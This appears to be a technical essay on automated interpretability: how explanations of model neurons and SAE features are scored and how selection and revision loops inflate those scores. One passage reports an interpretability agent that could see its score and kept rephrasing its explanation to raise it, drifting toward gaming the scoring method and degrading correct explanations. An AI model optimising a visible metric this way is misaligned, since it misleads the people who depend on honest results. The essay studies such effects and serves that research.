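Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn "uninterpretable patterns between the description and neuron activations", and could then give higher scores to descriptions that people find less interpretable. They suggest training a simulator on activations predicted by people instead. Their results with the prompted simulator are somewhat reassuring, but two language models can share a bias that people don't have.

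Later comparisons have similar problems. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of neurons that work together, using the explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues released. It compares machine-written descriptions of eight groups with an expert's. For descriptions of which input tokens matter to a group, the machine's averaged 0.774 and the expert's 0.779. For descriptions of which outputs a group promotes, the machine's scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648.

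The machine's figures are for the best of 20 candidates, chosen by the same score that the comparison reports. If all 20 were really as good as the expert's description, noise with a standard deviation of 0.09 would be enough to produce the lead of 0.164. The lead probably isn't all noise, but the comparison doesn't rule that out. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both explainer and simulator. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models for the two roles, because an explanation based on a misunderstood concept can score well if the simulator shares the misunderstanding.

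Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the same method to train a simulator for SAE features. Their explainer, trained to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, scored higher than the labels themselves (0.451 versus 0.433). They attribute this to noise in the labels, which is plausible because a model that imitates thousands of labels may average out individual mistakes. But the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may also have worked better with wording typical of those labels.

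### How much of the winner's score is real

Some of the inflation is predictable. Recall that a score is the sum of the explanation's quality $Q$, the luck of the contexts $L$ and the scorer's quirk $B$. Suppose that all three vary independently among a feature's candidates and follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$, $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_B$. The scores then have a standard deviation of

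$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Let $m_k$ be the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is $m_k\sigma_S$ above the average candidate's.

The earlier formula for regressional error shows how much of this is quality. If a candidate's score is $x$ above average, its quality is expected to be $x\,\sigma_Q^2/\sigma_S^2$ above average. The same holds for luck and quirk with their own variances on top. Selection looks only at the scores, so learning that a candidate won provides no further information about its quality once we know its score. Replacing $x$ with the winner's expected lead, $m_k\sigma_S$, gives

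$$\text{quality: } m_k\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S}, \qquad \text{luck: } m_k\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_S}, \qquad \text{quirk: } m_k\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_S}.$$

With 25 candidates, $m_k$ is 1.965. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, context luck 0.03 and scorer quirk 0.04, then $\sigma_S$ is 0.112 and the winner scores about 0.220 above the average candidate. Of this, 0.176 is real improvement, 0.016 is luck and 0.028 is quirk.

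So selection works well here, and 80% of the gain is real. The other 0.044 is a Goodhart effect. Scoring the winner on new texts removes 0.016 of that on average, or about a third, but the other 0.028 remains until someone uses a different scorer. A researcher who saw the score fall from 0.220 above average to 0.204 might well conclude that selection had barely inflated it.

These standard deviations are assumptions. The only relevant measurement is the gap of 0.04 that Choi and colleagues found, which suggests that context luck varied more in their experiment than assumed here. If selection caused the whole gap and the other two assumptions are right, $\sigma_L$ was about 0.05, and new texts would reveal about 60% of the inflation instead of a third. Nobody has measured $\sigma_B$ for candidate explanations of the same feature.

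The variance that van der Ben and colleagues found when they redrew the examples is the wrong source for $\sigma_L$, because each redraw also led to a new explanation. Their figure therefore mixes changes in the texts with changes in the explanation. It also includes luck that all candidates share, which doesn't affect which one wins.

### When to stop sampling

The table shows the expected result for different numbers of candidates. In the "noisy scorer" columns, the standard deviations of luck and quirk both increase to 0.10, the same as that of quality.

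| Candidates | $m_k$ | Real gain | Inflation | Real gain, noisy scorer | Inflation, noisy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.104 | 0.026 | 0.067 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.138 | 0.034 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| 25 | 1.965 | 0.176 | 0.044 | 0.113 | 0.227 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 0.201 | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.260 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.224 | 0.056 | 0.145 | 0.290 |
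| 1,000 | 3.241 | 0.290 | 0.072 | 0.187 | 0.374 |

With normal errors, sampling more candidates never makes the winner worse on average, but it takes more compute for smaller gains. The first ten candidates bring a real gain of 0.138, the next 15 add only 0.038, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.066. Real scores should flatten out even sooner, because a correlation can't exceed 1 and an explainer can produce only so many good explanations of a feature.

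Noise also affects how best to spend the budget. Choi and colleagues spent about three quarters of their money on generating descriptions and the rest on scoring them. Starting from 25 candidates, a 25% larger budget buys either six more candidates or twice as many scoring texts, which halves the variance that comes from which texts are used. Under the original assumptions, the extra candidates add 0.008 to the winner's quality and the extra texts add 0.003. With the noisy scorer, the candidates add 0.005 and the texts add 0.011, so improving the scoring first makes sense, although more texts don't reduce the scorer's systematic errors.

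A rise in the winner's score doesn't show whether the candidates differ in quality or only in scoring noise, because the expected score depends only on $m_k\sigma_S$ and rises the same way in both cases. If all 25 descriptions were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.112, the winner would still score 0.220 above average. The power law that Choi and colleagues found is useful for predicting scores, but it isn't by itself evidence that adding a fiftieth candidate makes descriptions better.

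### Why rare, large errors are worse

The result that more sampling never hurts assumes a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without that assumption. When $k$ is large, selection depends almost entirely on the top of the score distribution. About half the time, the winner among 25 candidates comes from the top 3% of what the explainer produces, and the winner among 64 comes from the top 1%. A scorer can therefore be accurate on nearly all explanations and still be wrong about the few that selection picks.

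Gui and colleagues assume that true quality has an upper limit and that the score adds an independent error to it. They prove that three kinds of error lead to different results as $k$ grows:

- With normal errors, the winner's expected quality rises towards the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially with their size, it levels off above the average.
- With heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially, it eventually returns to the average, so the winner is no better than a random pick.

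Suppose an explanation has an extremely high score $s$, and its quality is either good, $r_1$, or poor, $r_0$. A poor explanation needs a slightly larger error to reach $s$. What matters is how much rarer that larger error is, which is the ratio of the error's probability density $p$ at the two sizes:

$$\frac{p(s-r_1)}{p(s-r_0)}.$$

For normal errors, this ratio grows without limit as $s$ rises, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. For Laplace errors, the ratio stops growing. For heavy-tailed errors with a power-law density $p(x) \propto x^{-a}$, the ratio is $\left(\frac{s-r_0}{s-r_1}\right)^a$, which approaches 1. An error of 10.2 is then almost as likely as an error of 10, so an extreme score provides almost no information about quality.

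*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows the same contrast in a simulation with up to 65,536 candidates. The winner's true value rose steadily with normally distributed errors, but with errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above zero, the average for a random pick.

Simulation scores are correlations, which can't be greater than 1, so their errors can't have an infinite tail. But selection depends only on which candidate ranks first, so the problem can still arise if a small share of candidates reach the top for bad reasons. Suppose that one candidate in 100 contains wording that the scorer always ranks first, that such candidates are of average quality, and that the rest follow the original assumptions. The table below gives the approximate results.

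| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the wording | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 25 | 22% | 0.137 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.122 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Here it's best to stop at around 25 candidates. The score keeps rising after that, while the explanations get worse.

Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad explanations than for good ones. Suppose good explanations have a quality of 0.6 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, while bad ones have a quality of 0.4 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.12. With ten of each, the highest score averages about 0.65 among the good ones and 0.58 among the bad ones, so a good one usually wins. With 500 of each, the averages are about 0.69 and 0.76, so a bad one usually wins. Gui and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, this kind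 of selection can do worse than picking at random. This could happen with explanations if vague ones constrain the simulator's predictions less, but nobody has checked whether their scores vary more.

In practice, such declines may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs, and the share of correct programs was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Results could be better or worse for explanations scored by simulators.

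*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a more favorable result for best-of-k. If the probability of a high score falls off fast enough, the expected score can grow only about as fast as a power of $\log k$, so selection avoids the most severe failures. But this bound limits only the score, and doesn't guarantee that quality rises with it. It is also not much help here because explanation scores usually have a ceiling anyway.

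Gui and colleagues recommend taking a set of candidates whose true quality is known, checking whether the highest-scoring ones are better than average, and capping $k$ if they aren't. In their experiments, this check predicted very well where a cap would help, about as well as measuring how often the reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The spread of the top scores, without information about true quality, was useless as a predictor. For explanations, someone would have to judge the quality of the top candidates for a sample of features without relying on the scorer that ranked them.

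## Revising an explanation repeatedly against the same score

In a revision loop, the explainer proposes an explanation, tests show where it fails, the explainer edits it, and the scorer grades the new version. Best-of-$k$ gives the explainer no such feedback, so revision can fix mistakes that resampling would only repeat. However, each edit can also build on earlier edits that scored well by chance, which can't happen with separate samples.

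### How the loop works

In an early version of this method, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its explanations of GPT-2 after testing possible counterexamples. OpenAI reports in its summary that scores rose, but not by how much.

Invented texts can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the dataset. For the "Tom" after "Hello" feature, a few sentences with "Tom" but no "Hello" would be enough.

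A model asked to invent counterexamples can miss some, though. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) looks for existing sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. These hard negatives are better at exposing explanations that are too broad.

The designer of a loop also decides what the reviser sees. The texts on which an explanation failed show what to fix, while a score alone shows only whether the last edit helped, which encourages trial and error with the wording. Keeping the highest-scoring version avoids the risk of losing a good explanation to a bad edit, which comes with always keeping the latest version, but it brings back the selection bias of best-of-$k$. The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the explanation passes its tests, or when the score stops rising.

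### Gains on different tests

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 for every role in such a loop. GPT-5 read the ten texts that activate an SAE feature most strongly and proposed four explanations. For each explanation, it wrote a test text, received the feature's activation on it, then accepted the explanation, rejected it, refined it, or kept it and tried a different text. Finally, it combined the accepted explanations into one. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". Test texts with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, and the final explanation covered only "can't".

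Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on ten features in each of four layers of three models. They measured a generation score, which is the share of newly generated sentences that strongly activated the feature. Averaged over the 12 layers, this score was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for SAGE. Simulation scores on held-out texts, including weakly activating ones, were 0.64 and 0.71. In one layer, the generation score rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's method to 0.23 with SAGE, while the simulation score stayed at 0.65.

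SAGE accepts an explanation when a text written to fit it activates the feature, so it optimizes something very close to the generation score. The gain on held-out texts is smaller but is better evidence that the explanations improved, and SAGE's explanations did at least as well as Neuronpedia's on those texts at every layer. The rest of the generation gain isn't necessarily a Goodhart effect, because the two scores have different scales and replacing "contractions" with "can't" is a real correction. But generation scores barely penalize an explanation for leaving things out, so some of the gain could come from explanations that are too narrow.

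Other revision loops have also raised scores. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports 7.7% higher prediction accuracy on hard-to-explain SAE features, and *NeuronScope* (2026) reports higher correlations on neurons than one-shot methods achieve.

### Choosing and grading with the same scores

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that describes which inputs activate an SAE feature, which output tokens become more likely when the feature is amplified, and how the two relate. One feature, for example, responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the explanations and does most of the grading.

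The input score combines the share of prompts written to fit the explanation that activate the feature with the share of prompts just outside it that don't, and both shares must reach 0.8. The output score is the share of the feature's token promotion that the description accounts for, minus a penalty if the description also covers suppressed tokens. The functional score is a rating from 1 to 5 of the proposed relation between input and output. The agent revises whichever parts fail, for up to ten rounds.

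Across 250 features, DAFI used 2.92 rounds on average. It needed at most two rounds for 145 features and reached the round limit for 8. The share of features that passed every test rose from 8% to 80%. The table compares each feature's first explanation with its final one.

| Diagnostic | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two input rates | 35.2% | 64.4% | 0.4% |
| Output score | 69.6% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
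| Functional score | 55.2% | 38.4% | 6.4% |

Liu and colleagues take the small numbers in the last column as a sign that refinement is generally stable. But DAFI chooses the final explanation using the same scores. It picks a version that passes every test if there is one, and otherwise goes by the individual scores. This rule would leave few final scores lower than the first ones, even if most edits did nothing or made the explanation worse.

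Stopping as soon as an explanation passes makes it more likely that a bad explanation will pass by chance. Suppose the agent uses five prompts of each kind, which is consistent with the averages that Liu and colleagues report, and each prompt has a 70% chance of giving the desired result. The explanation should fail, but it has a 28% chance of passing by succeeding on at least four of the five prompts of each kind. If the agent keeps writing new prompts without improving the explanation, the chance of passing rises to 63% within three attempts and 96% within ten.

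Luck probably doesn't explain all of DAFI's passes. DAFI also stores lessons from successful revisions. After it had worked through 120 features, its pass rate on 50 other features had risen from 58% to 92%, while the average number of rounds had fallen from 4.00 to 2.42. Fewer attempts should mean fewer lucky passes, so the agent must have improved, though possibly only at passing these particular tests rather than at explaining features.

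An incomplete explanation can still score well. For one feature, DAFI found 22 activating tokens, including ways of expressing location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. An explanation that mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella" scored perfectly on both input rates. The prompts are based on the explanation, so none had to test whether it left out the other languages.

Liu and colleagues checked the judge against a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which agreed with 87.1% of the pass decisions on the output score and 80.4% on the functional score. Two of the researchers also rated 40 features without seeing the scores. One agreed with the functional pass decisions on 38 features and the other on 37. This is fairly good evidence that the functional score doesn't just reflect one model's quirks. But GPT-5.6-Sol saw the same evidence as the first judge, so it couldn't detect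 whether the agent had been lucky in gathering it. The agreement rates also don't show whether GPT-5.6-Sol was stricter than the first judge.

Revising explanations against a score also complicates using that score to compare systems. On 100 features, DAFI had an average input score of 91.4% and SAGE had 78.3%, but only DAFI had revised its explanations against that score. DAFI's first drafts scored 82.1%, so 9.3 points of its 13.1-point lead came from those revisions.

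*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* compares an initial explanation with up to four revisions and reports how often a revision ranks first on seven measures, but these win rates can't establish whether revision helped. A revision ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five versions were equally good and their order were random, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. This chance level would be lower if the revisions closely resembled each other, and 50% if they were identical.

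Some revisions clearly improved on the initial explanation. For one feature, the initial explanation described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology but missed that the texts were in French. All four revisions mentioned informal French.

### An agent that could see its score

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent around Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring explanations. The agent could look up activating texts, invent test cases, amplify the feature, and ask for an explanation's score. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating any further.

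In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found a correct explanation partway through and then revised it into a worse one. It rarely amplified features, because what it learned that way didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. The researchers also revised the agent's instructions, and with each revision its explanations became more like Delphi's, because explanations like that scored higher. They write that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scoring method.

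Yet on 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% over three scores, lower than the 83.8% for Delphi's one-shot explanations. The study is therefore useful evidence of how an agent behaves when it can see its score, but it doesn't measure a Goodhart effect. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both, as one would expect, since it selected on the reported score.

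Human experts averaged only 67.6%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better. Their judgment isn't independent, because the experts wrote those explanations to satisfy the researchers' own criteria. For one feature, the human explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. If Parkhamchuk and Payne are right about cases like this, raising the score could mean removing correct information.

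### How luck builds up

Suppose a loop scores every version on the same texts and none of its edits has any real effect. Each edit still changes the score by a random amount $Z$, because the new wording happens to suit some texts better and others worse. Let $Z$ be normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$. If the loop keeps only the edits that raise the score, the expected gain per round is

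$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, Z)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.02.$$

If the changes from successive edits are independent, ten rounds add about 0.20 to the score. A score of 0.60 would rise to about 0.80 without the explanation getting any better.

This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that every lucky gain survives all later edits. If each revision instead rewrote the explanation completely, the luck in its score would be unrelated to the luck in earlier scores. If that luck had a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 11 versions would gain only about 0.08. Small changes to a long explanation are probably closer to the first case.

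The number of errors left to fix also limits the gain. With 100 active and 100 inactive texts, a detection score of 0.80 means 40 wrong verdicts, and a gain of 0.20 would require correcting all of them. As fewer errors remain, a random change becomes more likely to reverse a correct verdict than to fix a wrong one.

Noise of 0.05 would also be unusually large for a set of that size. Each verdict is worth 0.005, so an edit would have to flip about 100 verdicts at random to produce that much noise. With only ten texts of each kind, flipping a single verdict changes the score by 0.05, so the problem is worst for loops that reuse small test sets. Many loops stop early, and three rounds would add only 0.06 to the score.

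### Why reused texts stop being held out

A held-out score is trustworthy because the explanation can't have adapted to the texts. Take a detection score on $n$ texts, half of them active. For one explanation that was fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the measured score $\hat{S}$ is likely to be from the true average $S$:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{S} - S| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

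With 200 texts, there is at least a 95% chance that the score is within 0.10 of the truth. Covering $M$ explanations at once multiplies the right-hand side by $M$. For 11 explanations fixed in advance, the margin grows only to 0.12.

Each explanation in a revision loop depends on how the earlier ones scored, so the bound has to cover every explanation the loop might have produced. Suppose the reviser learns only whether its last edit helped, and always reacts to the same feedback in the same way. The number of possibilities doubles with each round and reaches 1,024 after ten, which gives a margin of 0.16. After 100 rounds, the margin is 0.43 and the guarantee is almost worthless. The margin for 101 explanations fixed in advance would be only 0.14.

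If the reviser can read the failed texts, the guarantee disappears much sooner, because the reviser can write the peculiarities of those texts into the explanation, for example by adding clauses for individual exceptions. But the failed texts also help it find real mistakes. A sensible compromise is to let the reviser read one set of texts and keep a second set hidden.

### The reusable holdout and simpler remedies

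Even a hidden holdout set becomes a less reliable test when explanations are repeatedly revised using its score. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that slows this down. If it were applied to feature explanations, the reviser could study a working set freely, but only the procedure would have access to the holdout. The procedure scores each new explanation on both sets. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 0.04, it returns the working-set score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold.

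When the training and holdout scores agree, the reviser learns almost nothing about the holdout. When they disagree, added noise hides the influence of any single text. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, and the procedure stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The reviser can therefore make a great many queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

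Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the reusable holdout on data with random labels, which no classifier can predict better than chance. When they used an ordinary holdout to help choose variables, their classifier scored much better than chance on that holdout. With the reusable holdout, its measured accuracy was near chance.

The reusable holdout requires many texts. In a set of 25, each text accounts for 0.04 of the score, and noise large enough to hide one text's effect would also hide many real improvements. The method doesn't correct for a scorer's quirks, which inflate scores on both the holdout set and the set used for revision.

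A simpler remedy is to draw fresh texts in each round and score both the old and the new version on them, so that luck from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. In the example with useless edits, this inflates the winning score by only about 0.02 however many rounds there are, and rescoring the final explanation on one more fresh set removes that inflation too. However, ten rounds with 200 texts each require 2,000 texts, half of which must activate the feature, and a rare feature may not activate on enough texts.

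If the loop has to reuse its texts, it can require a minimum improvement $\delta$ before accepting an edit. The expected gain from luck is then

$$\sigma\,\varphi(\delta/\sigma)$$

per round, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. In the same example, a minimum of 0.05 reduces the gain over ten rounds from 0.20 to 0.12, and a minimum of 0.10 reduces it to 0.03. But a strict minimum also blocks good edits. An edit that truly improves the explanation by 0.03 would be accepted 73% of the time without a minimum and only 8% of the time with a minimum of 0.10.

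Capping the number of rounds also limits the role of luck, and may sacrifice little improvement. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds. But some features need more rounds. DAFI's first explanation of one feature failed every test, and it took five rounds to reach an explanation that passed them all, which was words for adding something in several languages. A loop could instead continue only while its tests reveal new failures. That rule would have stopped Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent before its 45 rephrasings.

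## Explanations that become too broad or too long

A search can raise an explanation's score by making it vaguer, until it fits every activating text and many others. It can also add cases, until the explanation is just a list of the examples used in the search. Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. A length limit discourages lists but favours vague labels because they are short, while a stricter test for precision discourages vague labels but encourages added exceptions and special cases.

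### Which scores reward which error

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that slightly too narrow explanations tend to score better on generation, while slightly too broad ones tend to score better on detection and fuzzing. Overly broad explanations also tend to do well on simulation. For the feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", EleutherAI notes that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that such errors become more severe in larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific.

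Simulation penalizes explanations that give only a topic, because the simulator has to predict which tokens are active. For one neuron, two of the candidate explanations that Choi and colleagues sampled mentioned little more than technical or official language, and scored 0.04 and 0.01. The explanation "the word stop" avoids this penalty because it names the right token and omits only the context.

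Detection may not distinguish between vague labels. Van der Ben and colleagues redrew the texts for one feature several times and kept getting broad labels about formal or technical writing. Two of these labels scored 0.600 on detection, but on simulation "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" scored −0.316 and "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" scored 0.707. Each redraw changed the texts as well as the label, so much of the simulation difference could be luck. Detection would give a search over such labels almost no guidance, and a search using simulation might just pick the label with the luckiest draw of texts.

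Broad labels usually do worse on generation scores, as with the web development label that He and colleagues tested. *FADE* (2025) also reports SAE descriptions so broad that it was hard to generate texts that reliably activated the feature, and warns against tuning an explainer on a single measure. But generation scores can also miss breadth. Suppose a feature responds only to "don't stop" but its label is "stop". If a model asked for texts containing "stop" keeps writing "don't stop", every text activates the feature and the score doesn't show that the label is too broad.

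Explanations can also be vague before any search begins. EleutherAI got vaguer ones when it asked the explainer to reason step by step.

### A label that fits one text in twenty

Suppose a feature is active on one text in 10,000, and a label fits all of those texts plus 5% of the others. If the inactive test texts are random, the label's expected balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.95) = 0.975.$$

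That looks excellent. But in a million texts, the feature is active on 100 and the label also fits 49,995 others. Only about 0.2% of the texts that match the label activate the feature. In general, if the feature is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of texts and the label fits a fraction $q$ of the rest, a label that misses nothing has a precision of

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma + q(1-\gamma)}.$$

When $\gamma$ is tiny, even a small $q$ ruins the precision while barely affecting the score.

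A search that maximizes balanced accuracy would choose this vague label over much better ones. For example, a label that fits 90 of the 100 active texts and only ten others in the whole million has 90% precision, but its balanced accuracy is 0.95, which is lower than the vague label's.

Using more random texts helps little. A label that fits one in 1,000 inactive texts has a precision of only 9%, but it has a 90% chance of fitting none of 100 random texts. Choi and colleagues used only five random texts per neuron. A label that fits 5% of random texts would fit none of those five 77% of the time.

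Drawing the whole test set at random doesn't solve this either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so it can't test the explanation.

If half of the hard negatives fit the vague label and a tenth fit the narrower rival, the vague label's balanced accuracy falls to 0.75 and the rival ranks first with 0.90. But if hard negatives replace only ten of 100 random texts, the vague label scores about 0.953 and the rival 0.945, so the search still wrongly chooses the vague label.

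The test contains far more borderline cases than ordinary text does, so the figure of 0.75 does not show how well the label would do on ordinary text. Hard negatives are useful for ranking explanations, but measuring real precision requires a sample of ordinary texts that fit the label.

### Why lists grow

The best explanation Choi and colleagues found for the neuron with the two vague candidates was a list of word fragments: "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ" and "EB". It scored 0.86, while the other four candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28. "НАБ" is "nab" in Cyrillic letters, so the neuron seems to respond to a similar fragment in two alphabets.

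The list is clearly the best of the five. Its score can't come from memorizing the scoring texts, because the explainer was given different ones. But the list includes "aty" and "EB", which don't contain "ab". The neuron's real pattern may be looser than "ab", or the explainer may have copied two accidental cases. A shorter explanation, "word fragments containing 'ab' in Latin or Cyrillic letters", would give a definite prediction for "crab" and "tab". With the list, the simulator has to infer whether they count.

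Scores often give a search a reason to keep doubtful entries. Suppose an explanation fits $T$ of the $A$ active texts and also fits $F$ inactive ones. Its intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the texts it fits and the texts that are active, is $T/(A+F)$. A new entry adds $a$ active texts and $b$ inactive ones. The score rises when

$$\frac{T+a}{A+F+b} > \frac{T}{A+F}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \text{IoU}.$$

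So the worse the current explanation is, the worse a new entry can be and still raise the score. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other scores.

| Score | Share of an entry's new matches that must activate the feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Any above zero | Any above zero |
| Balanced accuracy, random negatives | More than the feature's overall frequency | 0.01% for a feature active on one text in 10,000 |
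| IoU or F1 | More than half the current F1 | 30% if F1 is 0.6 |
| Precision | More than the current precision | 60% if precision is 0.6 |

When an explanation is a list of topics scored by balanced accuracy, a topic only has to do better than chance to raise the score. A search can therefore keep adding weakly related topics until the list is as broad as a vague label. This holds on average over all text. On a small test set, a topic can also raise the score by happening to match a single example.

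### Longer formulas, higher scores

An older method lets us observe this in explanations whose exact length is known. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) explained neurons with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", instead of sentences. For an image classifier, they used 1,105 labelled concepts and counted a neuron as active on the 0.5% of pixel positions where its value was highest. Their search started with single concepts, then repeatedly kept the ten formulas with the highest IoU and extended them with further concepts, up to a maximum length.

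The average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where scores were still rising at formulas of more than 30 terms.

Some rise is guaranteed, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return the best single one. The search also extended ten formulas in each of nine rounds, which comes to about 300,000 formulas tested per neuron if each concept can be added in three ways (OR, AND, AND NOT). The standard for adding a concept was also low, since at an IoU of 0.059 a new concept raises the score even if only 6% of its new matches are correct.

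Yet many of the longer formulas were meaningful. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with ten-term formulas and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, although its terms seem unrelated, because the dataset had no label for vertical rails. Such formulas are long because the vocabulary lacks the right term, which an explainer writing in English could use.

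Comparing each neuron's score with the model's accuracy when that neuron was active gives some idea of whether the extra terms were real. In the image model, classifications were more accurate when neurons with higher IoU were active, and this correlation grew stronger as formulas got longer. In the sentence model, the correlation was negative and clearest with short formulas. This is consistent with later terms adding mostly noise there, but doesn't prove it. The search could also memorize more easily in the sentence model, because it could choose from thousands of word concepts and had only 10,000 sentence pairs to fit.

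Vague formulas could score well too. Mu and Andreas marked one neuron in the sentence model "unclear". Its formula, which had an IoU of 0.586, required a noun in the first sentence and excluded a few words such as "sleeping" and "nobody". Most of the dataset probably fits that description. A formula that fits every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so a high score may be very weak evidence for an explanation when the neuron is active most of the time.

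### When a list is the right answer

Some features need a long explanation. Han and colleagues argue that many SAE features respond to several distinct patterns, which a single short explanation misses. For the feature that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles, the correct explanation is "Socrates or Los Angeles", because "Socrates" is too narrow and "famous names" is too broad. Parkhamchuk and Payne likewise suspect that the limit on scores comes from features with mixed meanings rather than from the methods for explaining them.

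A list of tokens may also be a complete explanation if the feature ignores context. To find such features, EleutherAI looked for those with at most 20 different tokens among their strongest activations. They then put each of these tokens into a sentence with 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature was still active. In GPT-2, a substantial share of the features in early layers passed this test.

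Counting the cases that occur only once helps to show whether a list is complete. Suppose 20 activating texts contain 14 different trigger words, nine of which appear once. The chance that the next activating text contains a new word is then about $9/20$, according to the Good–Turing estimate. A list of all 14 words would have perfect recall on the original texts but about 0.55 on new ones. If every word appeared several times, the list would probably be nearly complete.

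The entries should also predict new cases. If the "ab" neuron also activates on unlisted words such as "crab" and "tab", the explanation should state the general rule instead of a list. If it activates only on the listed fragments, the list is the right explanation.

### Close negatives

Ma and colleagues argue that existing explanations are too broad and do not account for features with several meanings. Along with hard negatives, they introduce a structured format that builds each explanation from components, and a tree-based method that refines it over several rounds. The format and the method both improved explanation quality, and the hard negatives exposed biases in existing interpretability methods. Ma and colleagues also traced how feature complexity and the mixing of meanings change across a model's layers.

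Splitting an explanation into components suits features with several meanings, because one component can then fail a test without the rest being rejected. But if a search revises explanations using close negatives, more negatives of the same kind are a weak test of the result, because an explanation can pass by listing exceptions. If most of the negatives for the "stop" feature happen to be about road signs, the search can produce "the word stop, except on road signs" and still omit the requirement for "don't" or "won't".

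Negatives from a different source would expose that. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) insert tokens into texts and use a language model to help find counterexamples. They worry that features selected for "reasoning" may instead respond to superficial cues that accompany it.

Similar features are another source. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a discrimination score. For each of $k$ features $g$ that are often active on the same texts as the target feature, take a text $t^+$ that activates only the target and a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$. A judge $J$ rates how well each text fits the target's explanation, and the score is how often it ranks the pair correctly:

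$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right].$$

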